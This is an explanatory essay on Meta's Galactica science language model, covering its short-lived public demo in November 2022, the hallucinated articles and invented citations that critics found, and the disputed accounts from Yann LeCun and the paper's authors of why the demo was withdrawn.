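# How Meta, Yann LeCun and the Galactica authors answered criticism of the Galactica demo

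## The model, the public demo and its withdrawal

Galactica is a family of large language models for science that Meta released on 15 November 2022. Researchers could download the models, and anyone could try Galactica in a public web demo. Scientists soon began posting examples of false text that it had written fluently and confidently, and Meta took the demo down on 17 November. Thirteen days later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which made the same kind of errors but became hugely popular anyway. Partly for that reason, the argument about Galactica has continued for years. The people who made and defended it, above all Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, have kept answering the criticism, and their answers do not always agree.

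### What Galactica was

The Galactica team grew out of Papers with Code, a website that helped people find the code for machine-learning papers. Its founders, Ross Taylor and Robert Stojnic, met in 2018, when Taylor was at a start-up incubator. Taylor had worked in sports betting and quantitative finance. Stojnic had a background in biology and computer science and was one of the original developers of Wikipedia. Meta bought the site in 2019. The team then gradually moved from running the site towards training large models, Taylor told the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in the 2024 interview *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*.

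The paper released with the model has nine authors, with Taylor listed first and Stojnic last, the position often given to the head of a group. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) set out to solve information overload. In May 2022, researchers submitted an average of 516 papers a day to the preprint server arXiv alone. Search engines can only point readers to documents, but the team argued that a language model could store what the documents contain, connect findings from different fields, and write literature reviews, lecture notes and encyclopedia articles on request. The team also had a more immediate use in mind. Taylor told Lambert about an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to add Galactica to the editor as a writing assistant that would supply citations when authors asked for them.

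Whether a language model can do such a job depends on how it produces text. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. To write, the program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and repeats the process. In training, the model predicts the next token of a real document, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the actual token gets a higher probability next time. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* compares this to a fill-in-the-blank game.

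The program generates text without checking whether it is true. The most likely continuation is usually correct when thousands of documents state a fact in similar words. But the program must still choose a next token when the training text offers little to go on, and it then produces text that looks like an answer but isn't one. Researchers call this hallucination.

In one extreme case, the demo returned an encyclopedia entry for a video game when the mathematician Johan Commelin gave it the title "Liquid Tensor Experiment", the name of a project he led to verify a difficult theorem by computer. The entry had the kinds of details found in entries on video games, including a developer, a publisher, a release date in July 2007 and an alien hero named Rex. According to the entry, it was the first Xbox 360 game to use the Kinect sensor, which Microsoft did not sell until 2010. Commelin posted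 the result in *Galactica*, a thread that Junyan Xu (2022) opened on a chat forum about machine-checked proofs.

Galactica generates references in the same way. The team marked the beginning and end of every citation in the training text, and one of its two methods was to put the title of the cited paper between the marks. When Galactica later cites a paper, it composes the title token by token. For a famous paper, it will tend to reproduce the real title. For an obscure point, it may combine a typical title with the name of someone who works in the field, and it has no catalogue to check whether the paper exists. Taylor and colleagues knew of this weakness, writing that models which store information in their weights "may blend information together", and noted a strong case for having future models look things up.

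The Galactica team experimented with the training text. They assembled 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers. Most of the rest came from code, reference works and databases of compounds, proteins and the like, and only 1% came from a filtered crawl of the web. The total was far smaller than the 300 billion or more tokens used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but the team chose the text carefully and trained on it several times. Better text gives a model better patterns to imitate, which should make some errors rarer, but the model still works by guessing.

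Galactica's results were good by the standards of 2022. When the team tested how well models could reproduce equations in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, Galactica scored 68.2% and the latest version of GPT-3 scored 49.0%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the largest Galactica model, with 120 billion weights, scored 20.4%, while Google's PaLM, with 540 billion, scored 8.8%. But Galactica still got about three in ten equations and four in five MATH problems wrong, which matters more to a user who wants a correct answer than how it compares with other models.

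### What Meta promised and what users found

The public announcements were bolder than that. On its website, the team gave its mission as organizing science and told visitors that they could use the model to "explore the literature, ask scientific questions, write scientific code, and much more". Bender and Hanna (2022) read this text aloud on their podcast a week later, in *Stochastic Parrot Galactica*. The launch post by Papers with Code, which Greene (2022) reproduced, said without qualification that Galactica "can summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles", among other things. LeCun went furthest, writing that Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything" from a text the user types in. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge called that claim simply false.

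The same web page also carried a notice of limitations, in which the team warned that language models, even large ones trained on good data, can hallucinate and come with "no guarantees for a truthful or reliable output".

Scientists tried the demo on subjects they knew. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found the output wrong or biased in every case, although it "sounded right and authoritative", as Vice reported. In some of his examples, the references credited real researchers with papers and code repositories that do not exist. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), Black feared an era of "deep scientific fakes", in which researchers would be cited for papers they never wrote and other authors would repeat those citations in their own papers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the technology, judged 85%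 of the demo's encyclopedia entry about him incorrect. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, reported that "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned no results. Taylor later confirmed to Lambert that the team had put a word filter on the demo and that it also caught inoffensive uses. These reports show that experts who asked about their own subjects ran into serious errors within two days, but they don't give an error rate, because people post their most striking examples.

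Those two days went as follows:

- 15 November, a Tuesday: Papers with Code announces Galactica on Twitter and links to the website, where visitors can try the model and get the weights. LeCun posts his description the same day.
- 16 November: criticism spreads. One widely shared complaint, from Dan Elton, is that Meta has answered a glut of papers with a machine that produces limitless plausible text.
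- 17 November, a Thursday: Commelin posts the video-game entry at 09:50 UTC. Early that morning, American time, Meta disables the demo. The Decoder reports that the page no longer works and that neither Meta nor Papers with Code has commented. The statement by Papers with Code follows, and then a post by LeCun, who blames casual misuse and asks the critics whether they are happy now.

Many accounts say that the demo lasted three days, which is right if one counts calendar dates. It was online for about two.

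### The official statement

Papers with Code announced in a three-sentence statement that it had "paused the demo for now". The team thanked everyone for trying the demo, said it appreciated the feedback received "so far from the community", and told researchers that the models remained available to those who wanted to study the work or reproduce the paper's results. Xu copied the full statement into the forum thread.

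In its statement, the team linked the feedback to the pause only with "and". Most readers will infer that the feedback led to the pause, and they are probably right, but the team did not say so. "Paused" and "for now" suggest a return, but the team named no condition for one, and Meta never reopened the demo. The team did not mention the invented references, the false articles or the filter. It neither admitted a mistake nor accused its critics of one, and referred to them only as a community that had sent feedback. When Vice asked Meta for comment, the company referred the reporter to the same statement, so for the moment that was Meta's whole official position.

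The statistician Andrew Gelman thought Meta's statement much more reasonable than LeCun's posts. In *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work*, on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, he credited the company with taking responsibility for its own code instead of blaming others. That seems half right. By writing "we", the company took responsibility for the decision to switch off the web page, but it did not say whether anything was wrong with the page or with how Meta had advertised it.

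Gelman also wondered what it could mean to pause the demo while the models stayed available. A demo and a set of weights reach different people. Visitors to the demo only had to type a title, and Meta's computers produced a finished article. To use the weights, someone has to download them, install software and find a machine to run them on. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the 120-billion-weight version takes up about 240 gigabytes, so it needs several data-centre processors. The smallest version has 125 million weights and will run on a laptop, but with much poorer results.

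Taking down the demo stopped casual use. Students could no longer get a literature review with invented sources in under a minute, and journalists could no longer take screenshots of Meta's own page recommending something harmful. But it did little to stop anyone who wanted to produce fake papers in bulk, because they could still download the weights and run the model without the demo's filter. Although the statement offers the models to "researchers", The Conversation noted that anyone could still use them, and Lambert remarked in 2024 that people could still set up their own demos. Meta also could not have recalled copies already downloaded. The pause therefore makes sense as a safety measure if the worry was that visitors would believe what they read, but it makes little sense as a defence against deliberate fraud.

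### Four accounts of the reason

The statement gave no reason. People at Meta offered explanations between ten months and three years later, after ChatGPT had changed how people saw the episode.

Thomas Scialom, one of the nine authors, was the first to explain the withdrawal. He told the podcast host Jon Krohn (2023), in *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM*, that the demo was removed "because of all the noise" on Twitter. Two months later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that Meta pulled it "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". In 2025 LeCun said that a small and exhausted team had taken the demo down.

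These three accounts can all be true. Scialom says what prompted the withdrawal, Pineau explains its purpose, and LeCun describes who acted and the state they were in. Tired researchers under heavy criticism might well take down the demo so that nobody else would be misled by it. LeCun's account has some support from a comment that Willison (2023) preserved, in which Taylor had already described the team of eight as "overstretched" at launch.

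The accounts differ on whether the public reaction or the danger to users was decisive, and so on whether the demo would have stayed online, with the same errors, if the reception had been quieter. Pineau's explanation is incomplete, because Meta knew on the first day that the output could be false and had put a warning on the website. Between Tuesday and Thursday, Meta learned how people used the demo, how bad the worst examples looked, and how angry scientists were. Pineau's remark that public expectations had run far ahead of the research fits this. Her motive may be sincere, but the public reaction is needed to explain the timing.

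Taylor told Lambert that the criticism, which he considers overblown, had reached a point where things no longer worked out. So far he agrees with Scialom. He then mentioned a further story about how the demo came down, which he was not sure he could discuss, and said that people would be astonished "if they knew the true reasons". Taken literally, "true" means that the public explanations leave out what mattered most. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's version, since a worn-out team that switches off its own web page has no obvious secret to keep. A decision higher up in the company, or advice from lawyers, would explain the reticence better. Taylor recalled in the same interview that Meta's leadership had once kept Papers with Code from hosting other people's models for fear of legal risk, but that is not evidence of what happened in November 2022. His remark about the "true reasons"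 was also an offhand one in a podcast, and may exaggerate the story behind it.

It is not known who ordered the withdrawal. Scialom's "we" could mean the authors or the company, Pineau spoke for Meta, and LeCun pointed to the team. Stojnic, who co-founded the group and is the paper's last-listed author, would presumably know, but no public statement of his own on the withdrawal is known. The team's account comes from the joint statement and from his colleagues.

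## LeCun's charge that critics misused the demo

LeCun was less diplomatic than Papers with Code. On the day of the withdrawal, he linked to the team's statement and wrote that the demo was offline for now. He added, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" Xu copied that post into the forum thread.

LeCun accused the people who had posted bad outputs of playing with a tool that had a proper use. Gelman reported that he also linked approvingly to someone who told Gary Marcus that the demo may have come down because people like Marcus had "abused the model and misrepresented it". LeCun did not fault Meta in either case.

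LeCun never laid out his defence in one place, but his posts from that week and his comments under Gelman's article add up to an argument:

1. Galactica helps a writer in the way that driving assistance helps a driver.
2. A driver with such a system still watches the road, and a responsible writer still checks the output.
3. The embarrassing outputs came from people who went looking for them.
4. People had long feared that others would misuse language models, and it had largely not happened.

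If these premises are right, the withdrawal took away a useful tool and protected nobody. LeCun only implied the second premise, through the comparison with driving. The third matters most for his charge, and it depends on the difference between misuse and malfunction. Misuse is harm from a user's bad purpose or carelessness, while malfunction is a bad result from the use the makers advertised.

### Bears, glass, references and a biography

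One of the first outputs to circulate was a wiki article about bears in space. In *A Few Words About Bullshit*, Marcus credited it to David Chapman, who has a doctorate in AI. The article fits LeCun's word "fun" better than any other example, but hardly anyone would have believed it, so it did no harm and is hard to call misuse.

Asking the demo for an article on bears in space was also an informative test. A human encyclopedist would object that the subject doesn't exist, but the demo returned an article in the usual format. The Signpost (2022), the newspaper of the Wikipedia community, gives a similar example, in which someone asks a language model why Richard Nixon decided to invade Canada and gets a reason. Meta had advertised wiki articles, so the demo's article was a malfunction, and the silly prompt only made it easy to see. The reader might not have noticed it with a less familiar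 subject.

The text on the benefits of eating crushed glass is the strongest example for LeCun's charge, because the title already contains the false claim and whoever types it is probably hoping for something terrible. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, published a screenshot, credited to the journalist Tristan Greene, presenting the advice in the sober style of a scientific paper. Spreading such a text to get people to eat glass would clearly be misuse, but typing the title to see what happens is what software testers do. The line between misuse and testing is unclear here, because the user supplied the falsehood and the model elaborated on it. Either way, the demo's word filter malfunctioned, since it blocked "AIDS" and "racism" but let this title through.

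The invented references under real authors' names were more clearly a malfunction. LeCun had promised "relevant references", but users who asked for a scientific text got references to papers that don't exist. Taylor later told Lambert that the team had raised the demo's sampling temperature to get better prose, knowing the citations would be less accurate. A higher temperature makes the program choose less likely words more often, so the makers' own settings contributed to the problem. An author who pastes such a reference into a paper without looking it up is careless and is also misusing the demo. But the researcher named on the fake paper has done nothing wrong and can't prevent the false attribution by checking references.

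Galactica's false biography of Marcus also counts as a malfunction. It got his birthday, education and research interests wrong, according to Amit Raja Naik (2024) of Analytics India Magazine. Marcus was hardly a neutral tester, but a student who wanted to know who he was would have typed the same title. Meta had offered wiki articles without saying which subjects to avoid, which weakens the objection that a biography isn't science. Taylor made a similar complaint in the comment that Willison preserved, writing that journalists had queried the model "outside its domain".

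Galactica also failed on prompts about science. On launch day, the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked it for a wiki article on an experiment to determine the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity. Physicists usually measure the constant in a laboratory, from the pull between small masses. *Experiment with GALACTICA* (Davis, 2022) records that the demo instead produced an article about a NASA space mission that tested general relativity. The article abbreviated the mission's name to GP-B and included a warning not to confuse it with Gravity Probe B, which is the same mission.

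In Xu's thread, Commelin asked for Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For an odd prime p, the theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ. The demo instead produced the claim that if p divides aᵖ + bᵖ − cᵖ, then p must divide a, b or c. This is a different statement, and it is false. With p = 3, a = b = 1 and c = 2, the expression equals −6, which is divisible by 3, although none of the three numbers is. The people in the thread found outputs like this hilarious, but they had typed the kind of title that a science demo should be able to handle.

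LeCun told Davis that Galactica was not meant for the "quick trials" people were posting. Davis answered that, in that case, the home page should not invite visitors to submit a title for a wiki article. The Algorithmic Bridge reported the exchange and sided with Davis. The page did offer quick trials, although LeCun is right that they can't show how useful a tool becomes with practice.

### Driving assistance and predictive keyboards

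LeCun introduced the driving analogy soon after the first criticism, in one of the posts that Bender and Hanna read aloud: "This tool is to paper writing as driving assistance is to driving." He said it would not write papers automatically but would greatly reduce the writer's mental effort. When the software engineer Grady Booch called Galactica dangerous and unethical, LeCun asked whether the same was true of Booch's predictive keyboard or a car's emergency braking. In the comments under Gelman's article, he called Galactica "a super predictive keyboard".

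These comparisons work only if the user can see the errors. A driver sees when the car drifts out of its lane. Someone using a predictive keyboard already knows what they want to write and can reject a wrong word at a glance. Readers of a generated article may not have seen its claims before, and an invented reference looks like a real one. They have to look up every claim, which takes much of the effort the tool was supposed to save.

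LeCun gave no measurements of how much effort remained. Bender asked whether Meta had run user studies, for example with a tired author writing in a second language just before a deadline. Hanna added that regulators test emergency brakes. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, thought such a system had desirable uses despite its flaws, but he too said Meta should have done more serious user studies first, according to Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense*.

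The analogy is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's own launch post, where he said Galactica would generate a paper with "everything" from a typed text. Gelman couldn't imagine that the critics had misrepresented the model more than LeCun had. When LeCun described the keyboard to him, Gelman replied that he had understood the launch post to mean a whole paper. LeCun did not address this in his next comment.

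The assistant LeCun described was a real plan, though. His driving analogy fits the planned Overleaf integration reasonably well, since authors there would have been writing their own text. In the public demo, however, visitors typed a title and received an article.

The modest description is also closer to what LeCun thinks of language models in general. He has long doubted that they lead to human-level intelligence. After ChatGPT came out, he voiced so many reservations that Marcus joked in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that he could have written them himself. In February 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun told a conference in India that even the most sophisticated language models can't match a cat's intelligence, ThePrint reported. This view is consistent with defending a writing aid, but it makes the launch post harder to explain.

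### The misuse that had not happened

By 18 November LeCun was repeatedly asking his critics "Where's the harm?" He argued that getting around Galactica's filters would be no easier for malicious people than writing the toxic text themselves. Three days later he wrote that if language models could so easily flood the world with disinformation, "it would have happened already", and that bots spreading misinformation had so far been little more than an annoyance.

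This was roughly right as a description of late 2022. The Decoder also noted that no AI-driven flood of fake news seemed to have arrived, even though models about as powerful as GPT-3 were by then openly available. LeCun's claim was weaker as a forecast, because the open models were only months old and OpenAI had released GPT-3 in stages, with measures against misuse. The good record therefore came partly from the kind of caution LeCun was arguing against.

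Hanna cited the 2016 American election and the genocide in Myanmar as evidence of the harm misinformation can do. That harm can be enormous, but nobody needed a language model to cause it, which if anything supports LeCun's argument that propagandists are not held back by a shortage of text. Bender gave a better reply, that Galactica could produce scientific-sounding text at scale, which is harder to write by hand.

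Michael Black worried mainly that false text would slip unnoticed into real scientific papers, a risk that remains even if LeCun was right about propagandists. Honest authors can cause this by trusting a tool too much, and the absence of disinformation campaigns is little evidence of how often they will. Withdrawing the demo may also have prevented some harm, since visitors who might have believed a fluent article could no longer get one.

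### Feedback or abuse

Gelman first objected to blaming Marcus for the demo's removal, since Meta had made that decision and Marcus didn't work there. He wrote that if LeCun wanted critics to keep quiet so that the company would leave "nice things" online, that was a strange idea of how science works.

LeCun answered in the comments that the Galactica team had taken the demo down themselves because they were so distraught by the reaction. He said the decision had not come from public relations, marketing or the management of FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. According to Gizmodo, he had given CNET much the same explanation within about a week of the withdrawal, well before Scialom's podcast interview with Krohn. Gelman replied that if the team made the decision, it didn't seem fair to blame the critics for it.

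LeCun had also written that the demo existed so people could "try it out, find weaknesses, and give feedback". Gelman asked how that differed from abusing it. LeCun answered that many critics had typed prompts about the benefits of antisemitism or of eating crushed glass and then announced that Galactica would destroy society. He compared this to banning kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them.

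Gelman still considered those prompts a legitimate way to find weaknesses, since other people might want to fill Google with antisemitic articles. He seems right about the testing, but LeCun has a point about the conclusions people drew, because a horrible answer to a horrible prompt doesn't show how much harm a tool will do. The two men also disagreed less than the knife comparison suggests. In the same discussion, LeCun said he was scared of machine guns in the hands of average citizens but didn't really mind them in the hands of a democracy's well-trained army. So he accepts that some tools are too dangerous to give to everyone, and the disagreement was over whether Galactica came anywhere near that.

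Some of LeCun's complaints about the critics are fair. He said that most of them had never tried the model, that some had accused his colleagues of bad intentions, and that others were reacting to Meta's name. Taylor, whose account partly supports LeCun's, told Lambert that "a lot of people were being malicious" by prompting for articles in markdown, a simple format for headings and text. He enjoyed some of the results, including a theorem on finding a girlfriend, but thought some people took it too far. He called the experience traumatizing. It isn't known what share of the prompts were malicious, and the malicious ones worked in much the same way as ordinary requests for a wiki article.

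The demo could also produce good text. A commenter on Gelman's blog asked it for a Wikipedia article on word embeddings, a standard way of representing words as lists of numbers, and posted the unedited result, which is a sound introduction that names the usual methods. Embeddings are a heavily documented topic in machine learning, so one would expect the model to be at its best there.

In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, the prominent AI researcher Andrew Ng (2022) called the technical work impressive, asked for less vitriol, and praised the authors for responding quickly. But he would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo opened, perhaps with limited-access trials. He also thought that distrust of Meta explained part of the reaction. Stability AI had faced little criticism for releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards,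 but Ng considered it reasonable to hold a large company with Meta's record to a higher standard. LeCun thought some critics had greatly overestimated the risks and undervalued the benefits. He may have been right, but nobody had measured either, which was why Ng wanted the trials.

### "YOU killed it"

The quarrel resumed on X in August 2024, in an exchange that Naik described in a newsletter. LeCun blamed Marcus, Booch and Black for killing Galactica with predictions of doom, and said that language models had not harmed scientific publishing since. He told Black that the negative reaction from scientists had led to the shutdown: "In simple terms, *YOU* killed it." Black replied that "the truth is that *YOU* killed it, not me", and quoted the launch post. Black had tested the post's claim, and Galactica had made up realistic-looking references.

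LeCun's explanation of why the demo came down is plausible, since it would probably have stayed online longer without the public reaction. But that doesn't mean Black was to blame. He had reported real failures of an advertised function, and he had no power to take the demo down. "Doomer" is also an odd label for Black, who said that he uses language models in his own research and wants more work on them, along with safeguards for public trust in science.

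Black expected LeCun to answer that Galactica was only a demo and not a product, as LeCun had done in 2022. He asked whether the public really saw the difference when Galactica came from Meta, had "a slick website" and was heavily hyped. Black offered no evidence about what visitors believed, but his argument doesn't need much. Calling something a demo tells people that it is unfinished, and they should forgive some errors. But a demo also demonstrates what its makers say it can do, so people who try exactly that aren't misusing it.

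Galactica was also closer to being a product than Meta suggested at the time. According to Gizmodo, a Meta spokesperson told CNET that Galactica was "not a source of truth" and was short-term research "with no product plans". The agreement with Overleaf was a kind of product plan, though the spokesperson may have meant only Meta's own products, or may not have known about the agreement.

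## What the authors later conceded about the release

The people who built Galactica were more self-critical than LeCun, but they took most of a year to voice their criticism in public. They faulted the way Meta had released the model, though none of them thought the model itself was bad.

### A base model "without checks"

Taylor made the frankest statement in November 2023, and Willison preserved it. Taylor wrote that the team was about a tenth the size of other language-model teams at the time and "lost situational awareness at launch". He said the team knew what critics might say but still released a demo of a base model "without checks".

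A base model is a language model that has only learned to continue text. If a user types a question about the boiling point of ethanol, the model may continue with the answer, the next question on an exam sheet, or a wrong guess from a forum, because any of these could follow such a line in its training documents. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with good answers, which makes an attempt at a good answer the most likely continuation. The examples can also include requests with a false premise, paired with a correction. Without such examples, a model given a title about the benefits of eating crushed glass will tend to write an article to match, because few articles begin by saying that their title is wrong.

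Lambert gave a harmless example when he interviewed Taylor. Asking Galactica in plain words for a poem about a sad goldfish didn't work, but writing the request as a heading, so that it looked like the start of a document, produced a good poem.

Taylor also told Lambert that Galactica solved about 48% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, at the first attempt. With 100 attempts at each problem, it got at least one right for 98% of them. The second test is generous, since someone who already has the answers must pick out the correct attempt. Still, the gap suggests that Galactica could produce correct answers to many problems without reliably favouring them over wrong ones. One way to train a model to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training makes it more likely to give the kind they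 prefer.

The Galactica team had taken a small step toward instruction tuning by mixing 358 million tokens of questions, summaries and other tasks into the training text, but 275 million of those concerned chemical properties and only 5 million were dialogue. In the paper, Taylor and colleagues wrote that they did not advocate this as an alternative to instruction tuning, which they said would likely be useful follow-up work. So they knew before the launch that the model lacked this step. Ross Taylor conceded more in *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026), a talk he gave with Chengxi Taylor, his co-founder at General Reasoning. He recalled that OpenAI had already published its InstructGPT results in 2022, in which people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Taylor said that his team should perhaps have paid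 closer attention.

Instruction tuning would not have made the demo truthful, however. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that a model trained only to continue text must hallucinate when it can't tell valid content from invalid. Later training can make this worse if it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer, because the model then does better by guessing. The lack of instruction tuning therefore better explains why the demo wrote the article about glass when asked than why it invented references.

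Taylor's "without checks" is slightly too harsh, since the demo did have a filter for forbidden words. But a word filter can't establish whether a sentence is true. The team opened the demo to the public without a verification layer to give assurance that the model's output was correct, although their paper had called for one under future work and described it as critical for production use.

### Why the team wanted a demo

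Taylor gave two reasons for having a demo. The first, in his 2023 statement, was to find out what scientists would ask a language model, so the team could use those questions for instruction tuning and RLHF. Scialom told Krohn that even people find it hard to come up with ten different kinds of instruction, let alone the thousands or millions that tuning needs. He thought OpenAI might have collected some of its examples from customers.

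The team wanted to use the public's questions for training, but the demo would have been more suitable for the public after that training. Limited-access trials, which Andrew Ng suggested at the time, could have solved this problem. They would have produced fewer questions, but from people who understood what they were testing. The open demo was heavily used, but much of that use came from people trying to make it fail. Taylor called it "a free goal we gave to journalists" and added that the team should have known better.

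Taylor's second reason was speed. He told Lambert that the team wanted to be first, though it could have waited for OpenAI to release something and then followed with an open version, as Meta later did successfully with Llama, its next family of language models. Language models weren't a priority at Meta then, and Taylor estimated that OpenAI had perhaps 200 staff. The team saw a premature demo as a quick way to gather information and catch up.

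In 2024, Taylor described the release as a calculated risk, saying the team knew the community might not be ready, especially for something with Meta's name on it. This differs somewhat from the 2023 account, in which the team had "lost situational awareness", which suggests an oversight. Both can be true if the team deliberately released the demo early and then, in the rush, neglected some easy precautions. Taylor accepted that they had probably taken far more risk than they should have. He also thought the release would have succeeded if events had gone differently. That is possible, but the demo would still have produced fabricated references even if people had received it better.

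### Four warnings

Taylor wrote that the demo carried four disclaimers about hallucination, and that the team had assumed in "good faith" that it could show the model "warts and all". He conceded that "obviously this didn't work".

The demo warned users clearly and prominently that its text might be false. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Why Meta Took Down its ‘Hallucinating’ AI Model Galactica?*, every result came with the notice "Outputs may be unreliable. Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." The News International's *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier* reports another warning, in capital letters, that told visitors never to follow a language model's advice without verification.

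But on the same website, Meta invited people to ask scientific questions and generate articles. Visitors who accepted the invitation would have treated the warning as routine software small print, since taking it seriously left little reason to ask for an article. The warning was also the same for every result, so it couldn't help anyone tell a good article from a bad one. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote in a post quoted by Analytics India Magazine that summaries of his work ranged from "hilariously wrong to actually mostly correct". He could tell which summaries were correct, but he pointed out that someone who didn't know him might not.

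The output's scholarly look made this harder. Tariq Desai, a data scientist, asked for a literature review on whether HIV causes AIDS, which it does, and got a text that gave the wrong answer and cited invented research. He told the magazine that the model seemed better at mimicking the form of scientific writing than its content, although he found it useful for exploring mathematics. Headings and references normally indicate that someone has done the work, but the demo supplied them whether or not the text had any basis. Anyone could also copy the text into another document without the warning.

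In 2022, Omar Sanseviero, who worked at Hugging Face, the company that hosts the model's files, suggested clearer warnings, a layout that looked less like a real paper, and a way for users to flag errors. The layout change seems the most useful for readers, because it would have removed a false sign of reliability instead of relying on them to ignore it. A flag button would also have suited the team, who wanted to learn from users, and given critics an alternative to posting screenshots. None of these changes would have made the output more accurate. Hugging Face's change log (2022) shows that on 18 November, the day after Meta took down its own demo, Sanseviero disabled the widget for trying the largest Galactica model on its page.

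### "To overclaim a bit"

Scialom told Krohn that the team was probably wrong "to overclaim a bit on the webpage saying it can write a paper", although that hadn't been their purpose. He also said they had presented Galactica "way too much" as something that could answer questions and do things, when it had not been instruction-tuned.

The second admission matters more than the first because answering questions and carrying out requests was the demo's purpose, while the first concerned a single exaggerated phrase that was easy to delete. "A bit" also understates the problem. Scialom's concession supports Davis and Black in their disputes with LeCun.

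Pineau attributed more of the problem to the public, whose expectations she thought were too high, although she told VentureBeat that Meta had "probably misjudged" them. She said Galactica was "absolutely a research project" with a "low-key release", in which Meta put it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the researcher tweeted about it. People then suddenly expected a product that would write their papers, which she said was "not the intent".

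The release did not look low-key from outside Meta, though it may well have felt that way inside, given the size of the team and the company's other priorities. Galactica had its own web address, galactica.org, and a public demo, and Meta's chief AI scientist promoted it to his followers as a generator of papers. MIT Technology Review reported, in an article that the AI Incident Database keeps in French translation, that Meta had encouraged everyone to try the demo. If Meta had wanted only researchers to look at the model, it could have published just the paper and the weights.

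Pineau's claim that writing papers was not the intent is also hard to accept. The team had an agreement with Overleaf to help people write papers. According to their own paper, they used Galactica to suggest missing citations and topics for the introduction, and to help write the abstract and conclusion. Pineau may have meant that nobody should let the model write a paper unaided, which would be reasonable, but LeCun's launch post had suggested otherwise.

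### The temperature setting

Taylor blamed the demo's invented references on its sampling temperature, which the team had set to 0.7. He told Lambert that the citations worked really well in the model itself.

The model gives every candidate for the next word a score, z. The program turns the scores into probabilities with this formula, where T is the temperature:

P(word i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

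The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by a small T stretches the differences between the scores, so the program almost always picks the top word. A larger T shrinks the differences and makes the other words more likely to be picked. This helps with prose, where many continuations are good and always picking the likeliest word tends to produce dull, repetitive text. It doesn't help with the title of an existing paper, which has only one correct continuation.

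An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that at each step there are only two candidates, and that the right one scores 3 points more than the wrong one. At T = 0.7, the program picks the right word with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3/0.7)), or about 98.6%. That sounds safe, but a reference of ten words needs ten right choices in a row, and 0.986 to the tenth power is about 0.87. One reference in eight would contain a mistake even though the model preferred the right word every time. With a lead of only 1 point, as might happen with an obscure paper, most references would go wrong:

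| Temperature | Ten-word reference intact, lead of 3 | Ten-word reference intact, lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | more than 99.9% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 87% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 62% | 4% |

Taylor's explanation is sound but incomplete, and the team could have fixed the problem it describes. The demo could have lowered the temperature at the marker that opens each citation and raised it again after the reference. It could also have looked up each title in a catalogue of real papers before showing it.

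However, a lower temperature doesn't help when the model gives its highest score to the wrong word, and the team's own tests in the paper suggest that this happened often. For 644 machine learning methods and datasets, the largest model correctly named the paper that introduced them 51.9% of the time. For 110 concepts from other fields, it did so 69.1% of the time. In the third test, which was closest to actual writing, the model was given a passage from a paper up to the point of a citation and had to supply the reference. It matched the original author's choice in 36.6% of 1,869 cases.

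These were good results compared with the search methods the team tested, the best of which managed 8.2% on the third task. A mismatch there isn't always an error, since several papers may suit the same sentence. But even when a search engine picks the wrong paper, that paper exists. The team chose to identify papers by titles rather than codes, having found that titles gave better accuracy but were more prone to hallucination in the smaller models. The temperature setting probably made the demo's references worse, but it can't account for all of the bad ones.

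Readers would not have found hallucination, the fault that brought down the demo, in the paper's limitations section. The team discussed it elsewhere in the paper and on the website, but gave it no heading in that section. The section covers the model's bias towards popular papers, for which the team thought the model would likely need additions before production use, and advises against relying on the model for general knowledge.

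### What they still defend

The authors limited their concessions to the release and continued to defend the model. Taylor told Lambert that the criticism was "obviously overblown", and in 2026 he still called Galactica "a bloody good model". Scialom told the podcast Latent Space in July 2024 that he still thought the model was "super awesome".

The benchmark results give them some support, and a model can be good for its time and still be unfit for a public demo. Scialom defended the citations, telling Krohn that people don't realise how good they were. He gave the example of asking for the paper on Chinchilla, a language model from Google's DeepMind, which Galactica found even though the name isn't in the title. But Scialom was describing a version that he had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Users of the demo never had that version, so his experience doesn't contradict theirs.

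Pineau claimed that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. The closest evidence in the paper is its result on TruthfulQA, a test with 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. Galactica picked the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT, an earlier Meta model, and 19% for BLOOM, an open model from an international group of researchers. The team acknowledged that Galactica's advantage was small and its score low. The test also involves choosing among given answers, which is a different task from writing an article with references.

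### Galactica Instruct and Llama

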